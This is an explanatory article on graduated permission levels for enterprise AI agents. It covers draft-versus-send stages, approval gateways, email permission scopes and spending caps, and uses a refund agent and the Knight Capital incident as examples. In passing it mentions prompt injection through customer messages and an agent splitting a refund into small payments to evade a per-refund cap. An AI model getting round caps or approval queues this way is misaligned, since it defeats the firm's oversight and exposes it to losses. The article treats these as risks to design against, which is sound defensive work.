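# Graduated permissions for enterprise AI agents: from drafting to acting alone

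## What a permission ladder is and where the idea comes from

A permission ladder is an ordered set of stages, each of which gives an AI agent more power to act without a person. Firms that use agents in customer service, finance or software maintenance often start with an agent that only advises staff, then widen its permissions as they gain evidence that it works well. The idea goes back to engineers in the 1970s who had to divide work between a human operator and an undersea robot arm.

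An enterprise agent is a large language model that a firm has connected to its own software. The model only produces text, so the code around it carries out the actions. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, with a customer number and an amount for example, the code runs the matching operation in the email, payments or records system and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Engineers call these operations tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent more broadly, as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions there.

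A permission is a rule about which tools the agent may use, on which data, and how far it may go before a person has to step in. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the last of these a separate setting, so an agent may be allowed to take part in an action, such as paying a refund, but not to complete it alone.

The ladder has four stages:

- At the suggestion stage the agent advises, and a person does the work and takes the action.
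- At the draft stage the agent prepares the finished item, and a person edits it and sends it.
- At the approval stage the agent prepares the action and carries it out, but only after a person says yes.
- At the autonomous stage the agent acts without prior human approval, though people may check afterwards.

A firm assigns a stage to an action type, meaning a class of actions with similar risk, rather than to the agent as a whole. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that lets its agent update outside code libraries alone, because the team trusts its automatic tests and vulnerability scanner to catch a bad update. Any change to the login code needs a human-approved plan and then review at every step. The same agent can therefore be at the autonomous stage for library updates and at the approval stage for login code.

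### Why two settings are not enough

An imaginary online retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a month, averaging $45. Its refund agent reads the customer's message, opens the order record, checks the delivery date against the returns policy and works out what the firm owes. If the retailer granted every request, it would pay out $90,000 a month.

The retailer could give the agent only read-only access. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes per request, or 100 hours a month in all. A read-only agent shortens the looking-up, but the clerk still has to decide each case, write to the customer and make the payment. Full access would save nearly all of the 100 hours, but it would also expose the whole $90,000 to the agent's mistakes, which can repeat more than a clerk's usually do. A clerk who misreads a clause of the returns policy may get a few cases wrong before a colleague notices, while an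 agent may get every case that depends on the clause wrong, including overnight and at weekends. If 5% of requests depended on that clause, the retailer would get 100 cases wrong in a month, worth $4,500 at the average value.

Between those two settings, the agent could draft every reply and leave the sending to a clerk, or pay refunds under $50 alone and ask about the rest. Because such options exist, *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) advises firms against a binary "agent allowed/not allowed" model and proposes five levels, from observing, through drafting and preparing, to two grades of acting alone. *Spec-Driven Development* calls an agent with no autonomy "a slow autocomplete" and warns that one with full autonomy will sometimes drift from the task.

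### From undersea robots to user roles

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, particularly their arms and sensors. Human divers were reaching the limits of safe working depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. Engineers could give the computer part of the job, but they had to decide which part. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation, at a time when a popular view held that a system was either automated or not.

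At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does the whole task without direction. Later authors usually print a condensed version of the original three-page table, in which the computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. Above level 7, the person learns less and less about what the computer did.

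The 1978 scheme already contains most of the permission ladder. Levels 2 to 4 correspond to the suggestion stage, level 5 to the approval stage, and levels 7 and up to the autonomous stage. Level 6 also belongs with the autonomous stage because nobody has to say yes, though it can look like approval. For example, a refund agent that pays after an hour unless a clerk objects will also pay if the clerk is away. Drafting has no level of its own in the scheme, perhaps because a robot arm doesn't produce a draft for someone to edit.

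Critics complained that the ten levels gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, though the scale was never meant as a design method. The levels also describe the relation between person and machine but leave out how much the machine controls, which matters more for a firm with money at stake. An agent that issues $20 vouchers and one that issues $2,000 refunds are both at level 7 if they act first and report afterwards.

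Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed replacing the single scale with a separate degree of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. For the refund agent, these are pulling up the order and tracking data, comparing them with the returns policy, deciding whether to pay, refuse or offer part of the sum, and making the payment. A retailer may fully automate the first two from day one, since looking up an order moves no money. The ladder's four stages then differ mainly in who decides and who acts. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. For example, the clerk who used to settle refunds now has to check the agent's refunds instead.

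Other fields built their own scales. The best known is SAE J3016, the car industry's six levels of driving automation. Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, credits it in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* with giving regulators, manufacturers and insurers a common vocabulary. He sketches six levels for AI agents on the same pattern. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that firms build in-house, traces the history from Sheridan and Verplank through Parasuraman and then adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang.

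Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the role left for the user, whereas Sheridan and Verplank described what the computer does at each level. The table applies Feng's levels to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | What the role involves | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request, or suggests and waits | A clerk handles the case and asks the agent to find the order |
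| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and do tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take over | The agent prepares routine cases, and the clerk takes the disputed ones |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences; the user requests changes but may be unable to take over | The agent works through the queue and asks how to treat a loyal customer's late return |
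| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it cannot proceed or needs sign-off on a consequential action | The agent pays small refunds and asks for a yes on large ones |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent settles every request |

The "approver" at L4 in this table has a different role from the person at the approval stage of a permission ladder. In the web edition, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the L4 agent makes most decisions itself and tells the user about the exceptions. An agent that must ask before every refund has low autonomy on Feng's scale, close to L1. Similarly, a refund agent at the autonomous stage will usually fall short of L5, because the retailer can still correct it, narrow its limits or reverse a payment, while an L5 user can only switch the agent off.

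Level numbers mean different things in different schemes, so a buyer learns little from a supplier's promise of a "Level 1 agent" unless the supplier names the scheme. In Feng's scheme, Level 1 means that the user directs the work. In *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, it means that the agent drafts, and in Reavis's proposal, it means that the agent executes each action after a person approves it.

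Commercial products do not always come with the lower stages in place. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, rated their autonomy from L1 to L5. It found that enterprise platforms assist at L1 or L2 while a customer is designing an agent, but that the live agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by a new email or a database change and working without human involvement. The survey names six products with this pattern, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit. It relied on public information, so it may have missed approval steps that some customers added. Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys rather than his own count, that most organisations with agents have no formal classification of autonomy.

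### Is autonomy really separate from capability?

Feng and coauthors' central claim in their essay is that autonomy is a design decision. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they argue that a developer can set it independently of how capable the agent is. To show this, they sketch how an agent would behave at each of the five levels with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). These sketches are possible designs, not experimental results, but a coherent description still gives considerable support to a claim about what a designer can choose.

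They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy. The retailer can therefore restrain its refund agent by removing the payments tool, which reduces its agency, or by requiring a person's approval before each use, which reduces its autonomy.

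If the claim is right, a firm should be able to keep a very able agent at a low stage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a real case, a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Each agent can write files, run commands and submit jobs. The agent must ask before it submits any workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. It must also ask before writing anywhere in the user's home directory outside the project folders, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. The developers report that they have moved no class of action to "autopilot", their term for acting without confirmation. However, edits inside the project folders go through without a prompt, so they are autonomous on the definitions above. The platform restricts everything riskier, even though the agent is able to do the work. *Separating Capability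 from Permission* (2026), which sets out a large enterprise's own framework, gives advanced coding agents as its example at A4 on a five-level scale of allowed autonomy, so the two organisations chose different settings for broadly similar tools.

Conversely, a weak agent can be given a lot of freedom. Feng and colleagues place Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft, at L5. Voyager dates from 2023 and runs on GPT-4, which later models far surpass, yet it sets its own goals in the game and pursues them with no human help. This was acceptable because its failures stay inside the game. The essay allows for L5 agents on similar grounds, where a closed environment keeps the consequences from reaching the outside world. A refund agent does not work in a closed environment. The software would still allow a weak one to act alone, but if it got one request in ten wrong, the retailer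 would mishandle 200 cases a month, worth $9,000 at the average value.

So the claim passes both tests if it is read as a claim about what a firm can choose. It doesn't show that the choice is a good one, which depends partly on the agent's capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of definitions and taxonomies, notes that in an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI systems become more capable. Feng's proposal for measuring autonomy similarly ties it to capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals and rejections, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes.

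If the pass mark in that procedure is 95%, the weak refund agent fails when it works alone, because it scores 90%. If it passes with a clerk approving or rejecting its decisions, the evaluator would call it an L4 agent, even if the retailer has set it to pay refunds without asking anyone. The procedure finds the least human involvement an agent needs to perform well enough, which can differ from the involvement its owner has arranged. That minimum is arguably more useful to a firm choosing a stage, but it isn't autonomy as the essay defines it.

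*Separating Capability from Permission* seems roughly right to say that an assessment of an agent's capability informs its allowed level of autonomy but does not determine it. That level also has to depend on the stakes. Reavis points out that the same level of autonomy carries very different risks for easily reversible actions and for financial transactions, and he asks whether any AI should handle financial transactions with only light supervision. An excellent refund agent might reasonably still need approval to refund a $600 coat, while a mediocre agent is allowed to send parcel-tracking links without approval.

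The retailer still needs a way to decide when to move its agent up a level. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes a separate level of autonomy for each of an agent's skills, observes that taxonomies such as Feng's describe the levels but not the conditions for moving from one to the next.

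## The four stages and how software enforces them

Before the retailer decides when to promote its refund agent, it has to know what a promotion changes. The four stages differ in who composes the reply or payment, who approves it, who executes it, and when a member of staff sees the result.

| Stage | Who composes | Who decides | Who executes | When staff see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | A person, using the agent's advice | A person | A person | Before it goes out, since they produce it |
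| Draft | The agent; a person may edit | A person | A person | Before it goes out |
| Approval | The agent | A person | The agent | Before it goes out, as a proposal |
| Autonomous | The agent | The agent, within the firm's rules | The agent | Afterwards, if they look |

Suppose a customer writes that her $45 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. At the suggestion stage, the agent finds the order and tells the clerk that the returns policy covers goods damaged in transit. The clerk decides whether to accept the claim, writes the reply and enters the $45 in the payments system. At the draft stage, the agent writes the reply and fills out the refund form. The clerk can reword the apology or correct the amount before he sends the reply and submits the form himself.

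At the approval stage, the clerk sees a proposal to refund $45 to the card used for the order, with the reply underneath and buttons for yes and no. If he presses yes, the software issues the refund and sends the reply. At the autonomous stage, the customer may have her answer within a minute, and the clerk may see the case only in a weekly sample or not at all.

Some schemes merge the two lowest stages. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* puts recommendations and proposed actions on a single level, at which the agent cannot itself cause a consequential effect. The "assist" level in *PegasusAI Studio* likewise covers both answers to questions and proposed changes that the user then applies. Merging the stages makes sense for security, because the agent can't pay or send anything in either case. But the clerk works differently when he has a draft, because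 he starts from the agent's answer instead of reaching his own.

### Stages that look alike

The draft and approval stages differ in who executes the action, but they are easy to confuse because the clerk may press a single button in both. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* defines a draft as something a human executes, and a prepared action as something a human approves for submission. At the draft stage the agent needs no access to payments or outgoing mail, so a fault in its software cannot trigger a payment or an outgoing message. At the approval stage some software must have that access, and the firm relies on it to wait for approval.

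The sender's name on a message doesn't show which stage the agent is at. Trengo, which sells a customer-service agent, offers a supervised mode in which a human approves every reply and action, and the replies go out under the human's name. If Trengo's software sends each reply once the human approves it, the agent is at the approval stage, even though the human's name makes it look like drafting.

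Approving a plan also gives a person less control than approving each action. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes an agent that handles service-desk requests. In its supervised mode, the agent proposes a plan, waits for a team member to select "Start Plan", and then works through the steps in order. It stops for help on steps where it has low confidence, which Atlassian says can include irreversible ones such as sending an external email. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how much authority a firm should give an agent, is stricter. Its "Act with Approval" level requires explicit human approval for each consequential external action.

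For the kettle refund, a plan might read "check the order, refund the customer, confirm by email". A clerk who approves this plan agrees to a refund before the agent has worked out the amount. The retailer could let the agent check the order once the plan is approved, but require separate approval for the payment.

Batch approvals need similar care. If the clerk sees a list of 40 refunds with the amount and payee of each, one click can count as 40 approvals, though he may not read all 40 lines. If he instead agrees to "all refunds under $50 this afternoon", he has moved those refunds to the autonomous stage for the afternoon, because he hasn't approved any particular one.

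An agent that waits a set time for objections and then acts belongs in the autonomous stage, like level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it goes ahead if nobody responds. In the approval stage, an unanswered request lapses or keeps waiting. At 2,000 requests a month, about 133 arrive over a weekend, worth about $6,000 at the average value. If no clerk works weekends, all 133 will still be waiting for approval on Monday morning. With a one-hour objection window, the agent will have paid nearly all the requests it judged valid by then, without anyone looking at them. The delay is still useful on weekdays, when a clerk who spots a mistake has time to stop it. A stop button, which Atlassian provides in both of its modes, gives less protection because the agent does not wait for anyone to press it.

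### One agent, several stages

A retailer may reasonably let the same refund agent issue a $20 refund on its own, require approval for a $200 refund, and only let it draft replies to legal complaints. Using one stage for the whole agent would either make clerks approve trivial refunds or let the agent reply to legal complaints without review.

Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 monthly requests are for less than $50 and average $25, while the other 500 average $105. Putting the whole agent at the approval stage means clerks must check all 2,000 requests, while putting it at the autonomous stage exposes the full $90,000 to the agent's mistakes. If the retailer assigns only refunds under $50 to the autonomous stage and keeps the rest at the approval stage, clerks check 500 requests, a quarter of the total, and the agent alone controls at most $37,500, about 42% of the money.

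The amount of money involved is only one way to classify actions. A reply to a legal complaint may move no money, but the customer's lawyer can quote it later. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how hard that is to undo, not on who authorised it. A clerk's approval may make a bad email less likely, but it doesn't make the email easier to take back. The retailer should therefore ask how it would undo an action before deciding how much supervision the action needs. For each task, Osmani (2026) also asks, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, what verification makes its level of autonomy defensible.

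The system also has to sort each action by type. Ordinary code can check whether a refund is over $50, because the amount is a number in the agent's request, but deciding whether a message is a legal complaint takes a judgement about language. If the agent makes that judgement and gets it wrong, it can give itself more freedom than the retailer intended. The retailer could avoid much of this risk by keeping all free-text replies at the draft stage and letting the agent send only fixed templates on its own, such as refund confirmations, which code can recognise.

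The retailer also has to record which stage it has chosen for each action type. *Spec-Driven Development* makes the level for each class of work an explicit, versioned decision. The retailer could do this with a file that lists every action type with its stage and keeps a history of changes. The refund agent should not be able to edit that file, and under *AI-GRACE* an agent may never expand its own privileges, even at a higher level.

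### Holding the agent to its stage

Consider a $200 refund for a coffee machine, which needs approval. The retailer places a gateway between the agent and the payments system, a program through which every payment request has to pass. The refund then goes through six steps:

1. The agent looks up the order with a read-only key and writes a request: refund, order 7301, $200, original card.
2. The gateway compares the request with the retailer's rules. Because the amount is not under $50, it puts the request in a queue of pending actions, and the agent pauses.
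3. The gateway shows a clerk the stored request, including the amount and the payee.
4. The clerk says yes. The gateway records who approved, the exact request and the time at which the approval expires.
5. The gateway checks that the request still matches the approval, that the approval is unused and in date, and that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.
6. The gateway pays with its own key, which the agent never holds, and marks the approval as used.

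The separate keys matter because a gateway can only check what passes through it. If the agent also had the payments key, a bug or a manipulated model could make a payment that bypasses the queue. Microsoft also separates access from approval in Azure SRE Agent, a product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and run modes determine whether it asks before acting. Even in autonomous mode, an agent that lacks a permission has to ask a person for temporary access.

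*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one way to build the pause in step 2. The agent works by writing code, and the system scans that code for calls to sensitive tools before running it. If the scan finds one, execution waits for approval. But a firm can configure the system to approve automatically, so having an approval queue doesn't prove that a person reviews the requests in it.

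#### What exactly did the clerk approve?

An approval that only records "refund for order 7301: yes" doesn't fix the amount. The agent could get approval for $200 and then submit $260, because of a bug or because it recalculated the delivery charge. The gateway prevents this by tying the approval to every parameter. A common method is to store the approval with a digest, a short code computed from the whole request. If the amount or the card changes, the digest no longer matches and the gateway blocks the refund.

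Payment law already has a version of this rule. European standards for remote payments require the code that a payer enters to be specific to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and any change to either cancels the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes the same rule for agents, and adds that trusted software should write the clerk's screen directly from the stored request. If the agent writes the description instead, the clerk may approve an action without seeing all of it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's loop of model calls and tool calls, and could measure in eight whether approval was tied to a specific action. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval.

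*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permission rules, implements the idea with one-use permits. A permit specifies an operation and its exact arguments, and the system rejects any call that doesn't match. The call must also satisfy the ordinary rules, so a clerk's approval cannot authorize a refund that the rules forbid outright. A permit counts as used even if the tool fails. The clerk therefore has to approve a refund again if the payments system times out, but this guards against a retry that pays the customer twice.

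Approvals can also become outdated. For example, a clerk may approve the $200 on Monday while the payments system is down, and on Tuesday a colleague may send the customer a replacement machine instead. If the approval expires after an hour, the gateway will not pay when the system comes back on Wednesday. But the colleague could act within that hour, so the gateway should also check the order again just before it pays.

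#### Why not just tell the agent?

The retailer could instead write "never refund $50 or more without asking a clerk" in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. A capable model will usually comply. But *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that a model cannot be responsible for enforcing its own limits. It may make a confident mistake, and it doesn't reliably distinguish commands from data, so a customer could write a message that the model mistakes for an instruction from the retailer, an attack known as prompt injection.

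Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude Code, its coding agent. Firms can set rules that allow a tool, require the agent to ask first, or block the tool, and a rule that blocks a tool overrides the other two kinds. The software around the model enforces these rules. Instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

AWS sells the gateway it recommends, and neither company's account gives a failure rate for prompt instructions. The argument for a gateway doesn't depend on that rate. An instruction makes a wrong payment less likely, but a model that has no payments key and can't bypass the gateway cannot make a payment the gateway blocks. The prompt is still useful because an agent given the rules will waste less time on requests the gateway would block.

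A check in code enforces the rule someone wrote, which may differ from what they meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only for "$500 or less". The rule printed beneath it permits amounts below 500, so John could not refund exactly $500. More importantly, the gateway can check that a refund is for $45 but not whether the kettle was cracked. A wrong refund within the limits passes every check, so the retailer also needs evidence about the agent's judgement.

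### Email, where drafting and sending may share a key

Drafting replies is a natural early job for an agent. The simplest way to enforce the draft stage would be to give the agent a key that lets it write drafts but not send them. Whether a firm can get one depends on its email provider.

Gmail has no permission that lets an application draft emails but not send them. An application that connects to Gmail needs one or more scopes, which are named permissions that the user or an administrator grants. Google's *Method*, the reference page for creating a draft, lists three scopes that allow it, and according to Google's descriptions all three also allow sending. The narrowest is gmail.compose, which Google describes as "Manage drafts and send emails". A separate scope for Gmail add-ons works only while the user interacts with the add-on, but it also covers both drafting and sending. Google advises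 developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, but even the narrowest one for drafting lets the application send. Gmail does offer a scope for sending email that doesn't include managing drafts.

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Outlook mail, has separate permissions for drafting and sending. An application needs Mail.ReadWrite to create a draft. This permission lets it create, read, update and delete mail, but Microsoft states that it "Does not include permission to send mail". The application needs Mail.Send to send an existing draft, and Microsoft lists no alternative. A retailer on Outlook can therefore grant its agent Mail.ReadWrite, withhold Mail.Send, and rely on Microsoft's servers to refuse if the agent tries to send.

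| | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest general permission to create a draft | gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Does it also allow sending? | Yes | No |
| Separate permission to send | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| What enforces the draft stage | The firm's own gateway | Microsoft's servers |

On Gmail, the retailer has to build the separation itself. It can give the gmail.compose key to a gateway that lets the agent only create drafts, not send them. This works as long as the agent can't get the key some other way. An agent that can run commands on the machine where the key is stored might find it, so the gateway should run on a different machine from the agent.

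Even on Outlook, Mail.ReadWrite is a broad permission for an agent that only drafts, because it also lets the agent delete customers' messages. When an administrator grants it to an application that runs without a signed-in user, it covers every mailbox in the organisation unless the administrator restricts it to particular ones. Microsoft now requires a further permission, with an administrator's consent, for certain changes to messages that are no longer drafts.

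Once an agent is promoted to the approval stage, the gateway must again ensure that the message it sends is exactly the one the clerk approved. Microsoft's operation for sending a draft takes the draft's identifier, not its text. If the clerk approves a reply at 10:00 and the agent, which still has Mail.ReadWrite, rewrites the draft at 10:01, a gateway using this operation will then send the new wording. To prevent this, the gateway can keep its own copy of the approved text and send it with Microsoft's alternative operation, which creates and sends a message in a single step.

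### Review modes in commercial products

Many enterprise products now let a firm switch between a reviewed and an autonomous mode. The labels are similar, but which stage an action is at depends on the details of each product.

In Azure SRE Agent's review mode, the agent proposes operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting an application, and an administrator selects "Approve" or "Deny". Only these operations are at the approval stage. The agent sends emails and posts to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, based on its own reasoning and the firm's instructions, unless the firm adds a separate control. An agent in review mode can therefore be at the approval stage for restarting a server and at the autonomous stage for writing to a customer.

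A new SRE Agent starts in review mode, but Microsoft sets the mode separately for each incident response plan and scheduled task, and those default to autonomous. The general setting applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own, so an administrator who sees "Review" on the settings page may still have plans that let the agent act without approval.

Atlassian's Request Resolver sets the mode by request type, which is similar to the action types of a permission ladder. Atlassian recommends autonomous mode when the steps are likely to be consistent and sensitive data is unlikely, such as for application access requests. It does not offer autonomous mode for onboarding new employees. A request in autonomous mode may still wait for a person partway through, because the agent pauses at steps where it has low confidence.

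Other products attach the setting to each tool. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, sorts its agents' tools into those that get data, those that generate content and those that take action. By default, only tools that take action wait for a user's review, but the customer can change this. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* also describes setting the mode on each tool when an agent works alone, but setting it once for the whole workflow when several agents work as a team.

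A setting per tool is too coarse for the retailer, because the same tool issues both $20 and $200 refunds. The retailer could put a gateway behind the tool to check the amount, or it could create two tools. The small-refund tool would reject anything of $50 or more in its own code and run without review, and the large-refund tool would always wait for a clerk's review.

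## Caps on transaction value and action volume

A gateway can check the amount of every refund, but the retailer still has to choose the limit. Firms already set such limits for their own staff. A retailer might let a clerk refund up to $250 and a team leader up to $1,000, and leave anything larger to the finance director. This is usually called delegated authority, and firms in some industries have to put it in writing. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contains a 1998 rule for firms that deal in derivatives outside an exchange. It requires them to have procedures that authorise specified employees to commit the firm to particular types of transaction, set any limits on the amounts, and provide for oversight.

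A limit on the value of each refund may be enough for a clerk because she works slowly. At three minutes per request, she can make 160 refunds in an eight-hour day, so a $250 limit holds her to $40,000 even if every refund is wrong. Under the same limit, an agent that pays one refund a second could pay out $21.6 million in a day. The clerk would probably also notice if she refunded the same order five times. An agent therefore needs explicit limits on total volume and repeated actions, which a person's pace and memory usually restrict.

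### Types of cap

A value cap limits how much money or other value the agent may commit in one action or over a period. A volume cap limits how many actions it may take in a period. A firm can also restrict who may receive the money. The table shows one setting of each kind for the refund agent, each with a fault that all the other caps would miss.

| Cap | Setting for the refund agent | A fault that only this cap stops |
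|---|---|---|
| Value per refund | Under $50 | A customer owed $9 gets $90 because of a misplaced decimal point |
| Value per customer | $100 in 30 days | One customer makes three false claims of $45 on three orders |
| Total value per day | $5,000 | A misread clause leads to 150 refunds of $45 to different customers |
| Refunds per day | 200 | A bug repays a $2 delivery fee to 1,000 past customers |
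| Refunds per minute | 5 | A bug pays 100 refunds of $40 within a minute |
| Permitted recipients | Only the card used for the order | A fraudster gets the agent to send someone else's $45 refund to his card |

The cap per minute gives staff time to react, though it doesn't reduce what the agent can pay out in a day. At five refunds a minute, the 100 refunds in the table take 20 minutes instead of one.

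### How much can a fault cost?

The limits of $50 a refund and 200 refunds a day would, on their own, let the agent pay out almost $10,000 a day. The $5,000 cap on the daily total stops it at half that amount, after about 100 refunds of the largest size. If refunds are smaller, the agent can reach the 200-refund limit first, since 200 refunds of $10 total only $2,000. It reaches both daily caps at the same time when refunds average $25, which is also the retailer's average for refunds under $50. The agent normally pays about 50 of these a day, worth $1,250, so both daily caps are four times the usual level.

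The largest possible loss also depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed:

maximum loss = days unnoticed × the smaller of (cap per refund × refunds per day) and (cap on the daily total)

If nobody notices a fault for three days, the retailer can lose 3 × $5,000, or $15,000, assuming the cap applies to any 24-hour period. If the cap resets at midnight instead, a fault that lasts from noon on Friday to noon on Monday falls on four calendar days, and the agent can pay out $20,000.

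The gateway can shorten that time by alerting a member of staff whenever the agent reaches a cap. But an alert won't reveal a fault whose losses build up slowly without reaching the cap. Suppose fraudsters discover a story that always gets the agent to approve a refund, and 40 of them a day collect $45 each. Their $1,800 a day and the usual $1,250 of valid refunds total $3,050, well below the daily cap. After 30 days the retailer has lost $54,000. A further cap of $50,000 a month, a third above the usual $37,500, would stop the agent on day 17, after the fraudsters had taken about $29,500. The retailer can reduce the loss further only by checking a sample of the refunds.

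### Splitting a payment and sharing a budget

An agent can easily get around a per-refund cap by splitting a refund. The $200 refund for a coffee machine needs a clerk's approval, but the agent could issue five refunds of $40 instead. Each is under $50, and together they use a small part of the daily caps. This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious or under an attacker's control. A model trying to satisfy the customer while keeping refunds under $50 may split the refund because five small ones comply with the rule.

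The cap of $100 per customer would stop the third $40 refund, but by then the agent has paid $80. It is better for the gateway to add up all refunds on the order and ask for approval when the next one would bring the total to $50 or more. The agent can then pay only the first $40 without approval. Customers can also split claims across several accounts. The retailer can group accounts by card or delivery address, but someone who uses a different card and address each time will avoid this check, and then only the caps on total refunds limit the loss.

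Caps per recipient have a similar weakness, because each new recipient adds a new allowance. Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee a separate budget in the rules that its customers sign for an agent. To add a payee, a customer must therefore also cap the total amount or number of payments to all payees. Removing a payee requires no such cap because it can only lower what the agent may spend.

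Suppose the retailer runs four agents, one each for email, chat, telephone and an online marketplace. If each has its own cap of $5,000 a day, a fault in the model they share can cost $20,000 a day, or $60,000 in three days. A single shared budget of $5,000 a day limits the three-day loss to $15,000, but a faulty chat agent could then use up the day's budget by mid-morning and leave the other three unable to pay anyone. The retailer could combine the two methods, with a daily cap of $2,000 for each agent and $5,000 for all four together.

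Simultaneous requests can also push spending over a shared budget. Suppose the agents have paid out $4,960 today and two of them request $40 each at the same moment. If the gateway checks both requests before it records either payment, both pass and the total reaches $5,040. With hundreds of simultaneous requests, the overshoot could be large. The gateway should deduct each amount from the budget before it pays, and restore the amount if the payment fails.

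### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers dealt with fast automated spending long before AI agents existed. On 1 August 2012, a software fault that ran for about 45 minutes cost the US broker Knight Capital over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

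Knight had a program that broke each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Its counter no longer worked, so the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

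The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would hardly have helped. Knight needed a cap on the total. The account where the unexplained positions were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but it recorded trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, and nobody acted on them.

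The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in November 2010. Its Federal Register release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), describes controls that "systematically limit the financial exposure" of a broker. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

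The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations covers several of the caps in the table. A broker must have controls that check each order before it reaches the market. They must be designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total, orders that are too large, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep these financial limits under its direct and exclusive control. A retailer that followed the same principle would not let the agent's supplier change the caps.

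The rule doesn't specify how high a broker's limits should be. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, guidance from SEC staff in 2014 left the amounts to "reasonable business judgment". The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, lists firms that chose limits unsuited to their business and others that relied on several separate control systems without checking the total across them. The example of the four refund agents shows the same problem.

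FINRA also found firms that raised limits during the day without approval, or had no procedure for lowering them again. If a faulty batch of kettles brings the retailer 300 valid claims in a day, the agent will reach its cap of 200, and a manager may want to double the caps for two days. FINRA's examples of good practice include documenting who approved such an increase and returning the limit to its original value. The gateway could restore the limit automatically if every temporary increase has an end date. FINRA also recommends testing whether a block works, which for the retailer means submitting a refund that exceeds each cap and confirming that the gateway refuses it.

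Knight's program contained no AI, and its losses, unlike refunds, depended on share prices. But a cap on the total works the same way whether an excess payment comes from old code, a model error or fraud.

### Signed limits for agents that buy things

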